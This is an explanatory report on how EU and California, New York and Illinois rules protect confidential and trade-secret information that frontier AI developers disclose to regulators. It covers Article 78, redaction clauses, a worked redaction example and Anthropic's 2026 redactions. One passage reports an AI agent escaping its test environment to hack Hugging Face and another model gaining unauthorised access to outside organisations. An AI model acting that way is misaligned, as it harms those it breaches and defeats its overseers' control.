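# Confidentiality and trade-secret protection when AI developers disclose unreleased models to regulators

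## What developers disclose before release and what they want kept secret

Companies that build the most capable AI models must now give governments information about them, some of it before release. The European Union requires this under its AI Act, and developers usually send the information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The US states of California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the subject. Developers also let government scientists test some models before release, by agreement.

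Much of what developers give regulators before release is routine. Some of it would be very valuable to a competitor, and some could help a thief, a hacker or someone trying to make a weapon. Confidentiality rules therefore govern who in government may read the material, whether the public can obtain it, and what a developer may cut from the documents it publishes. Makers of pesticides and medicines have followed comparable rules for decades.

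### What makes information a trade secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (Directive 2016/943) and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 use much the same three-part test. Information is a trade secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not know it and cannot easily find it out, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the directive, a combination can qualify even if every component is public. This suits AI training well, because a developer may use only published methods but keep secret the mixture of data, the order of the training stages and the settings that made them work.

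Trade secrets are not registered and have no fixed term. A rival that independently develops the same information may use it. Protection lasts until the information becomes generally known, so a developer that publishes a training method permanently loses protection for it, whatever its reason for publishing.

A developer that files a trade secret with a regulator in confidence ordinarily keeps its protection, because secrecy in this test is relative. A company does not lose a trade secret by telling employees or suppliers who have promised to keep it, and an official with a legal duty of confidence is in much the same position. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered pesticide data that Monsanto had filed with the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that a holder who reveals a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right, but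 that Monsanto kept a protected interest in the data it had filed while the statute guaranteed confidentiality. A developer that sends a secret to an office with no such duty, or fails to claim confidentiality where the procedure calls for it, may not have taken reasonable steps to protect the secret.

Authorities must often also protect confidential business information, a wider class that includes commercial information, such as a planned launch date, that may deserve discretion even if it fails the trade-secret test. The AI Act uses both terms. The three state laws allow developers to protect "trade secrets" but do not define the term, so developers and courts must take its meaning from general trade-secret law. That law is not quite uniform, because New York's courts have long used an older common-law definition.

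### Which developers the rules cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define frontier models and their developers in nearly identical terms. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model, so a company can fall under the law before it has a finished model. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

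Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. Large ones must also publish risk rules, summarise their risk assessments and file reports on internal use. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, a registration duty starts on that same day, while the duties to publish a risk framework and undergo a yearly audit start in 2028.

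The EU AI Act's strictest tier covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the initial threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other criteria.

### Four routes to the authority

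Governments get information from documents that developers publish, file confidentially, or provide at an authority's request, and from access to the model itself.

Publication is the most visible form of disclosure. All three state laws require a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out its rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to publish any material change within 30 days. The framework covers the company's models in general. A transparency report covers a particular model and is due before or when the developer deploys a new frontier model. Every frontier developer's report must give the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can include all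 this in a system card, the long technical document that developers already tend to publish with a model.

A developer can comply by publishing on launch day, so a state may learn nothing through this route before the public does. State officials also read the same redacted text as the public, without the passages the developer removed, because the company keeps the unredacted copy. Illinois will follow a similar pattern with its audits. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted version and send that version to the state.

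Confidential filings contain more information than public ones and can arrive much earlier. The main one under the American laws is the internal-use risk summary, in which a large frontier developer summarises any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The state receives only this summary of the assessment, which is due every three months by default, though each law allows another reasonable schedule. Because the filing is not tied to a launch, it can cover a model that is months from release or one that the developer never releases, and it is the most likely way for a state to learn officially about either.

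Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as deaths after a developer loses control of a model. California requires the report within 15 days of discovery, while New York and Illinois require it within 72 hours of the developer having grounds to believe that an incident has occurred. The reporting form must record whether the incident involved internal use, so these reports can also concern unreleased models. The registration statements that New York and Illinois require are less sensitive, containing little beyond ownership, addresses and contacts.

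European filings begin earlier still. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52* of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice can come well before release, and it must include enough information to show that the model meets or will meet the threshold. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Without that protection, an entry could reveal a model that its developer had not announced.

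The detail comes later, through the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary rulebook that developers can sign and rely on to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter calls for two main documents. One is the Safety and Security Framework, the counterpart of the American frontier AI framework. The developer must finalize it at least two weeks before putting the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, so the office receives it at least about a week before release.

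A Model Report describes a particular model, its risks and its safeguards. The developer must give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it submits an interim version without delay. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office has the complete test results. The AI Office still receives far more than any American state. It gets the full report, while California gets a summary, and it receives an updated version at least every six months for a developer's most capable models if they have changed.

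Developers hand over some documents only when an authority asks for them. The European Union's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, and to have it ready for the AI Office and national authorities. Signatories of the code must also keep a detailed description of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Neither text ties the request to a release date, so a developer may hold the most revealing description of its model for years without anyone in government reading it.

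In voluntary testing, officials produce the information themselves instead of receiving it from the developer. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release on a voluntary basis. The developer supplies a way to query the model, sometimes with safeguards reduced, and the agency holds its own prompts, transcripts and scores. The agreement sets the timing. A developer can give government testers access weeks before release without triggering the state-law duty to publish a transparency report, because the law's definition of "deploy" excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

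### Who could exploit the contents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Malicious actors are worth distinguishing by aim, because someone trying to break into a developer's systems would want different information from someone trying to make a pathogen.

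Competitors would look first at the training methods. Developers must use the Model Report to tell the AI Office about anything that materially changes the risk landscape. The European Commission's examples, all useful to a rival, include scaling laws (the relationships between a model's performance and its size, data or computing power) that suggest new ways of improving models, features of new architectures that save computing power, and techniques that make distributed training cheaper or more practical. The report must also outline the techniques and assets the developer intends to use on the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ from this one. The framework also includes an estimate of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier. Signatories and the AI Office treat such plans as subject to change, but the plans would still give a competitor a rough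 research timetable. When a report is late, the interim version must include the section on the changing risk landscape, so some of the most commercially valuable material reaches the AI Office first.

An attacker would turn to other parts of the same document. A developer must describe every security measure it has in place and how those measures meet its security goal, which would show an attacker how the model is defended. It must also describe each safety measure and its limitations. Incident reports can be even more useful to an attacker. The final European report must include a root-cause analysis covering the inputs that led to the harm and any way someone got round the safeguards. If the cause was a jailbreak (a prompt that makes a model ignore its restrictions), the report may well contain the prompt, which may still work. State frameworks must also cover the protection of unreleased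 models against theft, but these are public documents and a developer can keep the description general.

The raw test material is the part of a disclosure most useful to someone seeking weapons knowledge. The Model Report must contain all results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any longer record that adds materially to the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for many more samples. Developers test for capabilities related to chemical and biological weapons, and they must estimate the risk from the model at its full strength as well as with safeguards on, so some samples could include usable instructions. An American transparency report poses much less of this problem because it needs only summaries.

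Trade-secret law is a poor fit for material that is unsafe to publish. A transcript in which a model explains how to culture a dangerous virus has no obvious commercial value, and nobody would withhold it to protect a competitive advantage. State legislators addressed this gap by also letting developers redact information for other reasons, including cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

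A test result that a regulator needs can also interest competitors and people who want to misuse the model. Suppose an unreleased model outscores expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. The score is evidence of danger for the regulator, but a competitor could use it to judge how far ahead the developer is. The transcripts behind the score would interest someone trying to grow a pathogen.

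In autumn 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, studied how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors might reach dangerous capabilities before it or anyone else can prepare for them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the internal data that Anthropic let it see. The list covers nearly everything a rival would want, including training metrics, the computing power spent in each area of training, internal models' test scores and forecasts for a future model.

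METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

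Secrecy can also change how readers interpret a single number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. Both versions can be accurate, but the private one is plainly more useful to someone judging the risk. Anthropic chose to give access to METR, which is not a regulator. However, a large developer that assesses the same danger from its internal models will have to give California a summary, and will also have to decide how much to include.

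None of the required filings ordinarily contains model weights, the numerical parameters that are adjusted in training and determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. The state laws require a framework to explain how weights will be protected, and they treat the theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury. The European lists go no further than architecture, test material and descriptions of safeguards. Someone who stole a regulator's files would therefore have considerable help in imitating or attacking a model, but no copy to run. If documents do not settle whether a developer complies, the AI Act allows the Commission to request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

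## The European duty of confidentiality in Article 78

Article 78 of the AI Act governs what European officials may do with a developer's information once they have it. The same rules apply to a short notification about a model still in training and to source code the Commission has demanded. The Article has only five paragraphs, reproduced in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, and relies on other laws for much of its force.

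### Who must keep the secrets

The duty applies to the Commission, the national authorities that police AI products, the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems ("notified bodies"), and anyone else "involved in the application of this Regulation". The last phrase covers consultants, outside testers and the Act's scientific panel, but its limits are unclear. Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work in November 2026. One of the forum's two co-chairs works for a civil-society group and the other for an AI analytics company. The Article plausibly binds such people if they receive anything confidential. It does not bind a rival or a journalist who obtains a leaked file, because neither is involved in applying the Act. A developer would have to rely on ordinary trade-secret law against them.

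Article 78 requires everyone it covers to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law". For Commission staff, the main law is Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It forbids EU officials and other staff to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, their business relations and their costs. The ban continues after they leave, so it would still apply to a scientist who moved from the AI Office to a developer. The EU's Staff Regulations contain a similar ban, and the Commission can dismiss an official who breaks it. National officials are bound by their own countries' secrecy laws, so the same leak can have different consequences in different member states.

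### What the Article protects

The Article names five interests. The first covers intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. The others are the effective implementation of the Act (inspections and audits, for example), public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. The list opens with "in particular", so it is not exhaustive.

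Officials can rely on the security interest to withhold dangerous test transcripts that are not trade secrets. Some of the other interests protect the authority more than the company. For example, the Commission can keep the details of an investigation confidential even if the developer would prefer to publish them.

Trade secrets and the rest of the first category lose this protection in "the cases referred to in Article 5" of the Trade Secrets Directive. Article 5 tells national courts to dismiss a trade-secret claim in four situations:

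- The defendant was exercising the right to freedom of expression and information, which includes press freedom.
- The defendant revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest.
- Workers told their representatives something that the representatives needed to know to do their job.
- The defendant was protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

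These are defences for someone a company is suing, and they fit awkwardly into a rule for regulators. Suppose an AI Office scientist finds that a developer left failed safety tests out of its Model Report, and gives the evidence to a newspaper. The misconduct ground would seem to remove Article 78's protection for the developer's trade secrets. It would not affect the other four interests the article protects, and it could not release the scientist from Article 339, because a treaty outranks a regulation. The scientist would be safer using the Staff Regulations, which protect an official who reports serious wrongdoing internally or to the EU's anti-fraud office and then, if nothing happens within a reasonable time, to the head of another EU institution or the European Ombudsman. That protection does not cover leaks to the press.

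The fourth ground could matter more in practice, since a regulator responsible for public safety can fairly easily point to a legitimate interest. It is unclear how far an authority could rely on it. Recital 167, which explains Article 78, does not mention the exception.

### Collecting, securing and deleting information

Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk from AI systems and exercising their powers. This limits speculative requests, although the authority makes the first judgement about what it needs. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine, which it can challenge in the EU courts. The limit applies only to data that authorities request. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice send the AI Office their Model Reports because the code calls for them, so nobody first checks whether the office strictly needs each item in these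 reports, which are the most sensitive documents it receives.

The authorities must also put in place "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures". The Article names no technical standard and does not require encryption, offline storage, or security clearance for officials who read a frontier developer's files. It is more specific about certain high-risk AI systems that police or immigration authorities develop themselves. The technical documentation for those systems must stay on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with the right clearance may see it.

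General EU rules fill part of this gap. Regulation 2023/2841 requires EU institutions to manage their cybersecurity risks, and the Commission has internal rules for sensitive information. But these rules cover everything an institution does, so a developer could not tell from them whether the AI Office will protect a list of working jailbreaks more closely than a routine letter.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* require developers to submit files through a platform called EU SEND and state that it protects their confidentiality, integrity and authenticity. The Commission's competition department, which uses the same platform, lists its safeguards in the European Commission's *EU SEND*. They include encryption, two-factor login, checksums that reveal whether a file has changed, and a record of each transfer. These measures protect documents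 in transit, but the guidelines do not explain where the AI Office keeps them afterwards or how many people can open them.

Authorities must delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose, but the Article sets no date. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission tests models and conducts cases that may end in a fine, gives the Commission five years from the conduct in question to impose one. Each investigative step, including a request for documents, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, and litigation can extend that total. The Commission could reasonably argue that it needs a file for as long as a fine remains possible. Much of the file's information about training methods would be obsolete by then, but a description of how the developer protects its model weights might not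 be.

### Passing information to other authorities

A developer has little say over whether the authority that receives its filing passes it to another public body. Article 78 requires officials to consult before disclosing information that authorities have exchanged in confidence, but only if disclosure would jeopardise public and national security. The information must also concern high-risk systems for biometrics, law enforcement, or migration and border control that police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use. Even then, officials must consult the national authority that supplied the information and the body using the system, but not the developer.

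The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, faces a stricter test. When it requests a developer's documents, it must describe how it will keep them confidential. The panel's rules, reproduced in Springflod's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information*, let the AI Office refuse a request if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

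The duty of confidentiality in Article 78 does not affect authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, or any duty to provide information under national criminal law. If the AI Office learned from a confidential incident report that a released model was helping people break into hospitals, it could warn hospitals without the developer's consent. Article 78 does not specify how much detail the warning could contain, but EU law generally requires public bodies to go no further than necessary, so the office would probably have to leave out the prompt that made the attack work.

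The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary and in line with international and trade agreements. They must first have an arrangement with the other country guaranteeing "an adequate level of confidentiality". The developer has no right to notice or to object. The provision covers "regulatory authorities", so it is a doubtful basis for sending a Model Report to Britain's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test models but do not regulate them.

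### When the duty began

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 113 sets a general start date of 2 August 2026 for the Act, with exceptions. The current version, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, lists Article 78 among the parts that "shall apply from 2 August 2025". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, a page on a widely used reference site, wrongly gives 2 August 2026. The error is easy to make because the Commission's powers to request information and test models are in the same chapter and did start in 2026.

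The difference matters because developers had to notify the Commission of their most advanced models from August 2025. The duty of confidentiality in Article 78 began on the same day, a year before the Commission could fine anyone. If it had begun on the later date, a year's worth of filings would have arrived without its protection.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments. The legislators did not change Article 78 or its start date, but they added rules on business secrets for cases about AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) that the AI Office supervises. A company facing a fine can see the office's file under negotiated terms that protect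 other companies' secrets, and the office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act. If a system is part of a very large online platform, a recital allows officials to reuse information between the AI Act and the EU's platform law only if the company agrees.

### An unreleased model's path through the system

The developer's first filing is usually the notification about the computing threshold. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to add the model to its public list, and the Commission has recently been cautious about what it discloses. In September 2026 it declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German article that cites the technology site heise.

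It is unclear how far the Act applies to a model that its developer never plans to release. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 noted in a legal analysis, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the AI Office has no power to demand documents about an internal model. Even if that argument succeeded, Article 78 should cover information about the model that the developer provides voluntarily, because it protects whatever officials obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities".

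A developer must complete the technical documentation by the time its model goes on the market. The transparency chapter of the European Commission's code offers a template, the Model Documentation Form, with boxes showing whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies (those that build products on the model). The AI Office gets the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream companies get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. The AI Office and national authorities can also see how the developer trained the model and why it made its main design choices, but downstream companies cannot.

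The AI Office can request items from the form on its own initiative or on behalf of a national authority. The office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for the officials' tasks at that time. It therefore cannot collect every developer's form in case it proves useful later. The recommended length is 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the training process, far less than a developer must put in a Model Report.

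Developers send most of the other documents to the AI Office without being asked. The code also calls for them to publish some material, but they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

| Information | Who receives it | What the developer or Commission must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a systemic-risk model | AI Office | An entry on the Commission's list, subject to trade secrets |
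| Model Documentation Form | AI Office and national authorities on request; downstream companies without asking, for the items meant for them | Nothing |
| Safety and Security Framework | AI Office | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | AI Office | A summary on the same condition, with broad results and safeguards |
| Serious incident report | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Nothing |
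| Summary of training content | Everyone | The whole summary |

A developer that has not signed the code must instead explain to the AI Office how it intends to comply with the Act.

These limits hurt downstream companies most. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model must show that the tool complies with the Act, but trade-secret protection can prevent it from getting the technical details it needs to do so. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) argues that the Code of Practice does not close this gap. To address it, the Act requires a written agreement between the two companies. The 2026 amendments explicitly extend this requirement to suppliers of AI models and add fines for violations, but the requirement does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

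### Requests, tests and case files

On 24 August 2026, soon after it gained the power to demand information, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, headed "Simple request for information", as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The Commission did not publish a full list of the recipients, according to 虎嗅网.

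Some of the questions concern particularly sensitive material, and full answers would help anyone planning to break into the companies questioned. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report about requests that followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

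A developer may be able to withhold some legal advice under legal privilege, which Madden discusses as a possible exception to the duty to hand over documents in *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege*. In EU competition cases, privilege covers advice from independent lawyers qualified in Europe but not advice from a company's own lawyers. If the courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, an American developer might have to hand over a frank memo from its in-house counsel about a failed safety test.

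The Commission can also test the model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. Under the implementing regulation, it can ask for access to the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more. Each decision must specify the access and its conditions, and the access must suit the purpose of the test.

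The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the test. A developer that could see the test questions could train its model to pass. But switching off the logs also leaves the developer without its own record of what the testers saw or copied, which would make a later leak harder to trace.

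The Commission may bring in independent experts. It may well need them, since the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check their security arrangements. The expert must follow both Article 78 and Article 339. If the expert fails to keep secrets safe, the Commission can end the appointment, which is the only penalty the implementing regulation provides.

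Business secrets face a further risk if the Commission opens a case that could lead to a fine, because the accused company has a right to see the evidence, some of which may come from its competitors. The company receives the documents that the Commission relies on, with business secrets redacted. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the full file, and they may not show it to their client. If one of them takes a job with the client or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these outside advisers.

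When a developer supplies documents for such a case, the Commission can set a deadline for it to justify each confidentiality claim, provide a redacted version and briefly describe what it removed. If the developer misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

### What a developer can do about a disclosure or a leak

If the Commission decides in one of these cases that it may disclose something the developer considers confidential, it must tell the developer and allow a week for objections. To disclose it over an objection, the Commission must give a reasoned decision and then wait at least another week. In that time the developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and, more urgently, to suspend it. A week is little time to prepare such a case, but winning after publication would be of limited use because the information could not be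 made secret again.

This procedure applies in cases that may end in a fine. There is no equivalent timetable for a Model Report submitted in the ordinary way, although the EU courts have long required the Commission to hear a company before giving its business secrets to a complainant. A separate access-to-documents law covers requests from the public.

A developer gets no such warning of an accidental leak or a theft, and Article 78 does not require an authority to tell a developer that it has lost the developer's data. The AI Act also provides no fine for a public authority that leaks. By contrast, a developer that withholds information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act allows fines against notified bodies that lack proper confidentiality procedures, but those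 bodies certify high-risk systems and have no routine role with frontier models. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions, but only over the AI systems that they themselves use.

The developer's main remedy is to sue the EU for damages under Article 340 of the Treaty, which it must do within five years. The developer must show that the institution committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect the developer, that the developer suffered actual damage, and that the breach directly caused the damage.

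Courts have awarded damages for breaches of confidence by the Commission. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), Stanley Adams, an employee of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, had secretly given the Commission evidence of the company's anti-competitive conduct. The Commission handed over documents that allowed the company to identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. The Court of Justice held the Commission liable but halved the damages, partly because Adams had not warned it that the documents could identify him. The case gives developers a reason to mark the parts of a filing that would be dangerous to disclose.

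Proving where a leak came from is harder, especially if the developer has also given the information to outside evaluators and American agencies. *Franchet and Byk v Commission* (2008) offers some help. Two senior EU statistics officials sued over press leaks about a fraud investigation into them. The court was willing to ease the burden of proof where a leak could have had several causes and the institution was best placed to explain it but had offered no evidence. It awarded the pair €56,000 for harm to their reputations and feelings. A frontier developer's losses could be thousands of times larger, but it would have to prove them. If a rival released a similar model six months after a leak, the developer would need to show that the rival had used the leaked method rather than finding it independently.

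A developer can seldom sue the official responsible for a leak, because EU staff have immunity for acts performed in their official capacity. However, the Commission can waive that immunity, and selling a secret to a competitor is unlikely to count as an official act. If a national authority leaks, the developer must go to that country's courts, where the rules on damages and secrecy vary. It can also use trade-secret law against a company that knowingly uses the stolen information, and a court can order that company to stop. Such an order may be more useful than damages from the authority if the company is a European competitor, but it is little help if a foreign intelligence service has the file.

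## Redacting published documents under the California, New York and Illinois laws

The California, New York and Illinois laws use almost the same words to let a developer decide what to remove from its main safety documents before anyone in government reads them. In Europe, officials mostly read documents in full, and Article 78 governs what they do with them.

### What a developer may remove

The California, New York and Illinois laws let a developer make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The redaction clauses are section 22757.12(f) of California's Business and Professions Code, section 1421(5) of New York's General Business Law and section 10(g) of the Illinois Act. New York's clause comes from *S. 8828*, the 2026 Senate bill that replaced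 the first version of the RAISE Act.

Those are the only grounds, so a developer cannot redact a passage because it is embarrassing, might encourage a lawsuit, or contains commercial information that falls short of a trade secret. The Illinois law is clearest on the last point. Its clause letting developers restrict what auditors may copy refers to "trade secrets and confidential business information", but its redaction clause covers only trade secrets. Courts usually assume that such a difference is intentional.

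The trade secrets must also be the developer's own, so a developer could not redact an outside evaluator's private test questions on that ground. It could probably still redact them to comply with other laws, since revealing another company's secret can break trade-secret law.

None of the three laws defines "necessary". American courts have sometimes taken the word to mean "indispensable" and sometimes little more than "useful", the meaning the Supreme Court used for the powers of Congress in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). The stricter meaning seems more likely here, at least in California, where courts must interpret the law liberally to further its purposes, mainly transparency. Under that meaning, a developer that could protect a secret by cutting a phrase or rounding a number may not delete the whole paragraph.

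However, the clause has no public-interest exception. A developer that needs to remove a passage to protect a trade secret may do so, no matter how important the passage is to the public's understanding of a danger.

The published document must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, which plausibly means the kind of information the developer removed and its ground for doing so. The description can be vaguer where full detail would defeat the purpose of the redaction. For instance, a developer that removed a working jailbreak would not have to name the safeguard that the jailbreak defeats. The developer must keep the removed information for five years, although the laws do not specify when that period begins.

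The redaction clause applies to documents that developers publish under the transparency section of each law, mainly frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports. It does not cover the incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use that developers send to the state in confidence.

A developer can often avoid the redaction clause by writing less. A transparency report need only summarise the developer's risk assessments, so leaving out a detail does not count as redaction, and the developer does not have to mark the omission, explain it or keep a record of it. The main limit is that all three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

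New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each required subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. A framework general enough to need no redactions in California might therefore not be detailed enough for New York.

### A worked example

Suppose a large developer is about to release a model. Its draft transparency report contains four sentences about biological risk, and the company's lawyers propose cuts to all four.

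| Draft | Lawyers' version |
|---|---|
| The model solved 61% of our virology laboratory problems, while human experts averaged 40%. | The model solved [redacted] of our virology laboratory problems, while human experts averaged [redacted]. |
| Training on 40,000 worked solutions from retired virologists raised its score by 18 points. | Training on [redacted] raised its score by [redacted]. |
| Our filter blocked 97% of dangerous requests but failed when testers reworded them in a particular way, which we describe below. | Our filter blocked 97% of dangerous requests but failed when testers [redacted]. |
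| An outside evaluator advised us to delay the release until we had fixed the filter. | [redacted] |

Redacting the test scores is excessive. A rival would like to know them before the launch, but the report comes out with the model, and any customer can then run similar tests. Information that outsiders can easily find out is not a trade secret. The law also specifically requires large developers to summarise their results. The lawyers would have a better case if the scores came from a version without safeguards, which customers cannot test. Even then, the company could report that the model did better than the experts without giving the figures.

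The cuts to the sentence about training are sound. A competitor could use the dataset's size, source and effect on the score to work out what to buy and how much improvement to expect. Readers still learn the fact that matters most for safety, which is that the developer's own training made the model better at virology. Deleting the whole sentence would have removed that fact too.

The developer can also justify redacting the method of getting past the filter on public safety grounds, for as long as the method works. Readers can still see how often the filter succeeded and that testers found a way around it. Once the developer fixes the filter, this justification may no longer apply, but none of the laws expressly requires the developer to restore the passage.

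None of the permitted grounds for redaction covers the evaluator's advice. The company might argue that it never had to include the advice, because the law requires it to summarise only "the extent to which" outside evaluators were involved. That argument would be risky if the company presented the outside evaluation as reassuring elsewhere in the report, because leaving out the advice could then make the report misleading.

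The developer must also describe the two redactions it can defend. "We have removed some confidential information" would not be enough, because it identifies neither the kind of information removed nor the ground for removing it. A short note could be adequate: "We removed the source, size and measured effect of a training dataset because they are trade secrets. We also removed a method of bypassing our filter because publishing it could endanger the public."

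### What developers redacted in 2026

The clearest examples from 2026 involve Anthropic, because outsiders have described both what it published and what it withheld. For instance, Brinsa found that only the private version of Anthropic's August risk report included a central estimate that AI had sped up the company's research by just under a factor of two.

Anthropic could plausibly call that estimate a trade secret, because rivals did not know it and it would help them judge how far ahead the company was. Removing it seems less clearly necessary, because the figure does not reveal how Anthropic achieved the speed-up. Publishing a range such as 1.5 to 2 would have given the public much more information about the risk while giving competitors little they could copy.

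Anthropic redacted METR's assessment because the details might speed up other developers. That reason could support a trade-secret claim. It could also support a public-safety claim, for anyone who thinks a faster race between AI companies is dangerous. Under the state laws, a developer would have to make clear which ground it was using.

It is uncertain whether those laws apply to either document. METR wrote the assessment, and no state required Anthropic to publish it. The laws more plausibly apply to the risk report, because a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework promises public risk reports, the developer arguably publishes them to comply with the law and must describe its redactions. A developer can redact a purely voluntary report as it likes, as long as what remains is not misleading.

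Frameworks and system cards seldom need redactions, because developers write them for the public and choose how much detail to include. A reader who finds no redactions in a system card therefore cannot tell whether the developer left information out by writing a shorter summary.

### The Illinois auditor

Only Illinois gives an outsider a legal right to see what a developer has redacted. Starting in 2028, auditors will check each year whether large developers comply with the state's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The redaction clause is one of the rules the auditor must check, so the audit should cover whether each redaction was necessary and whether the developer described it properly.

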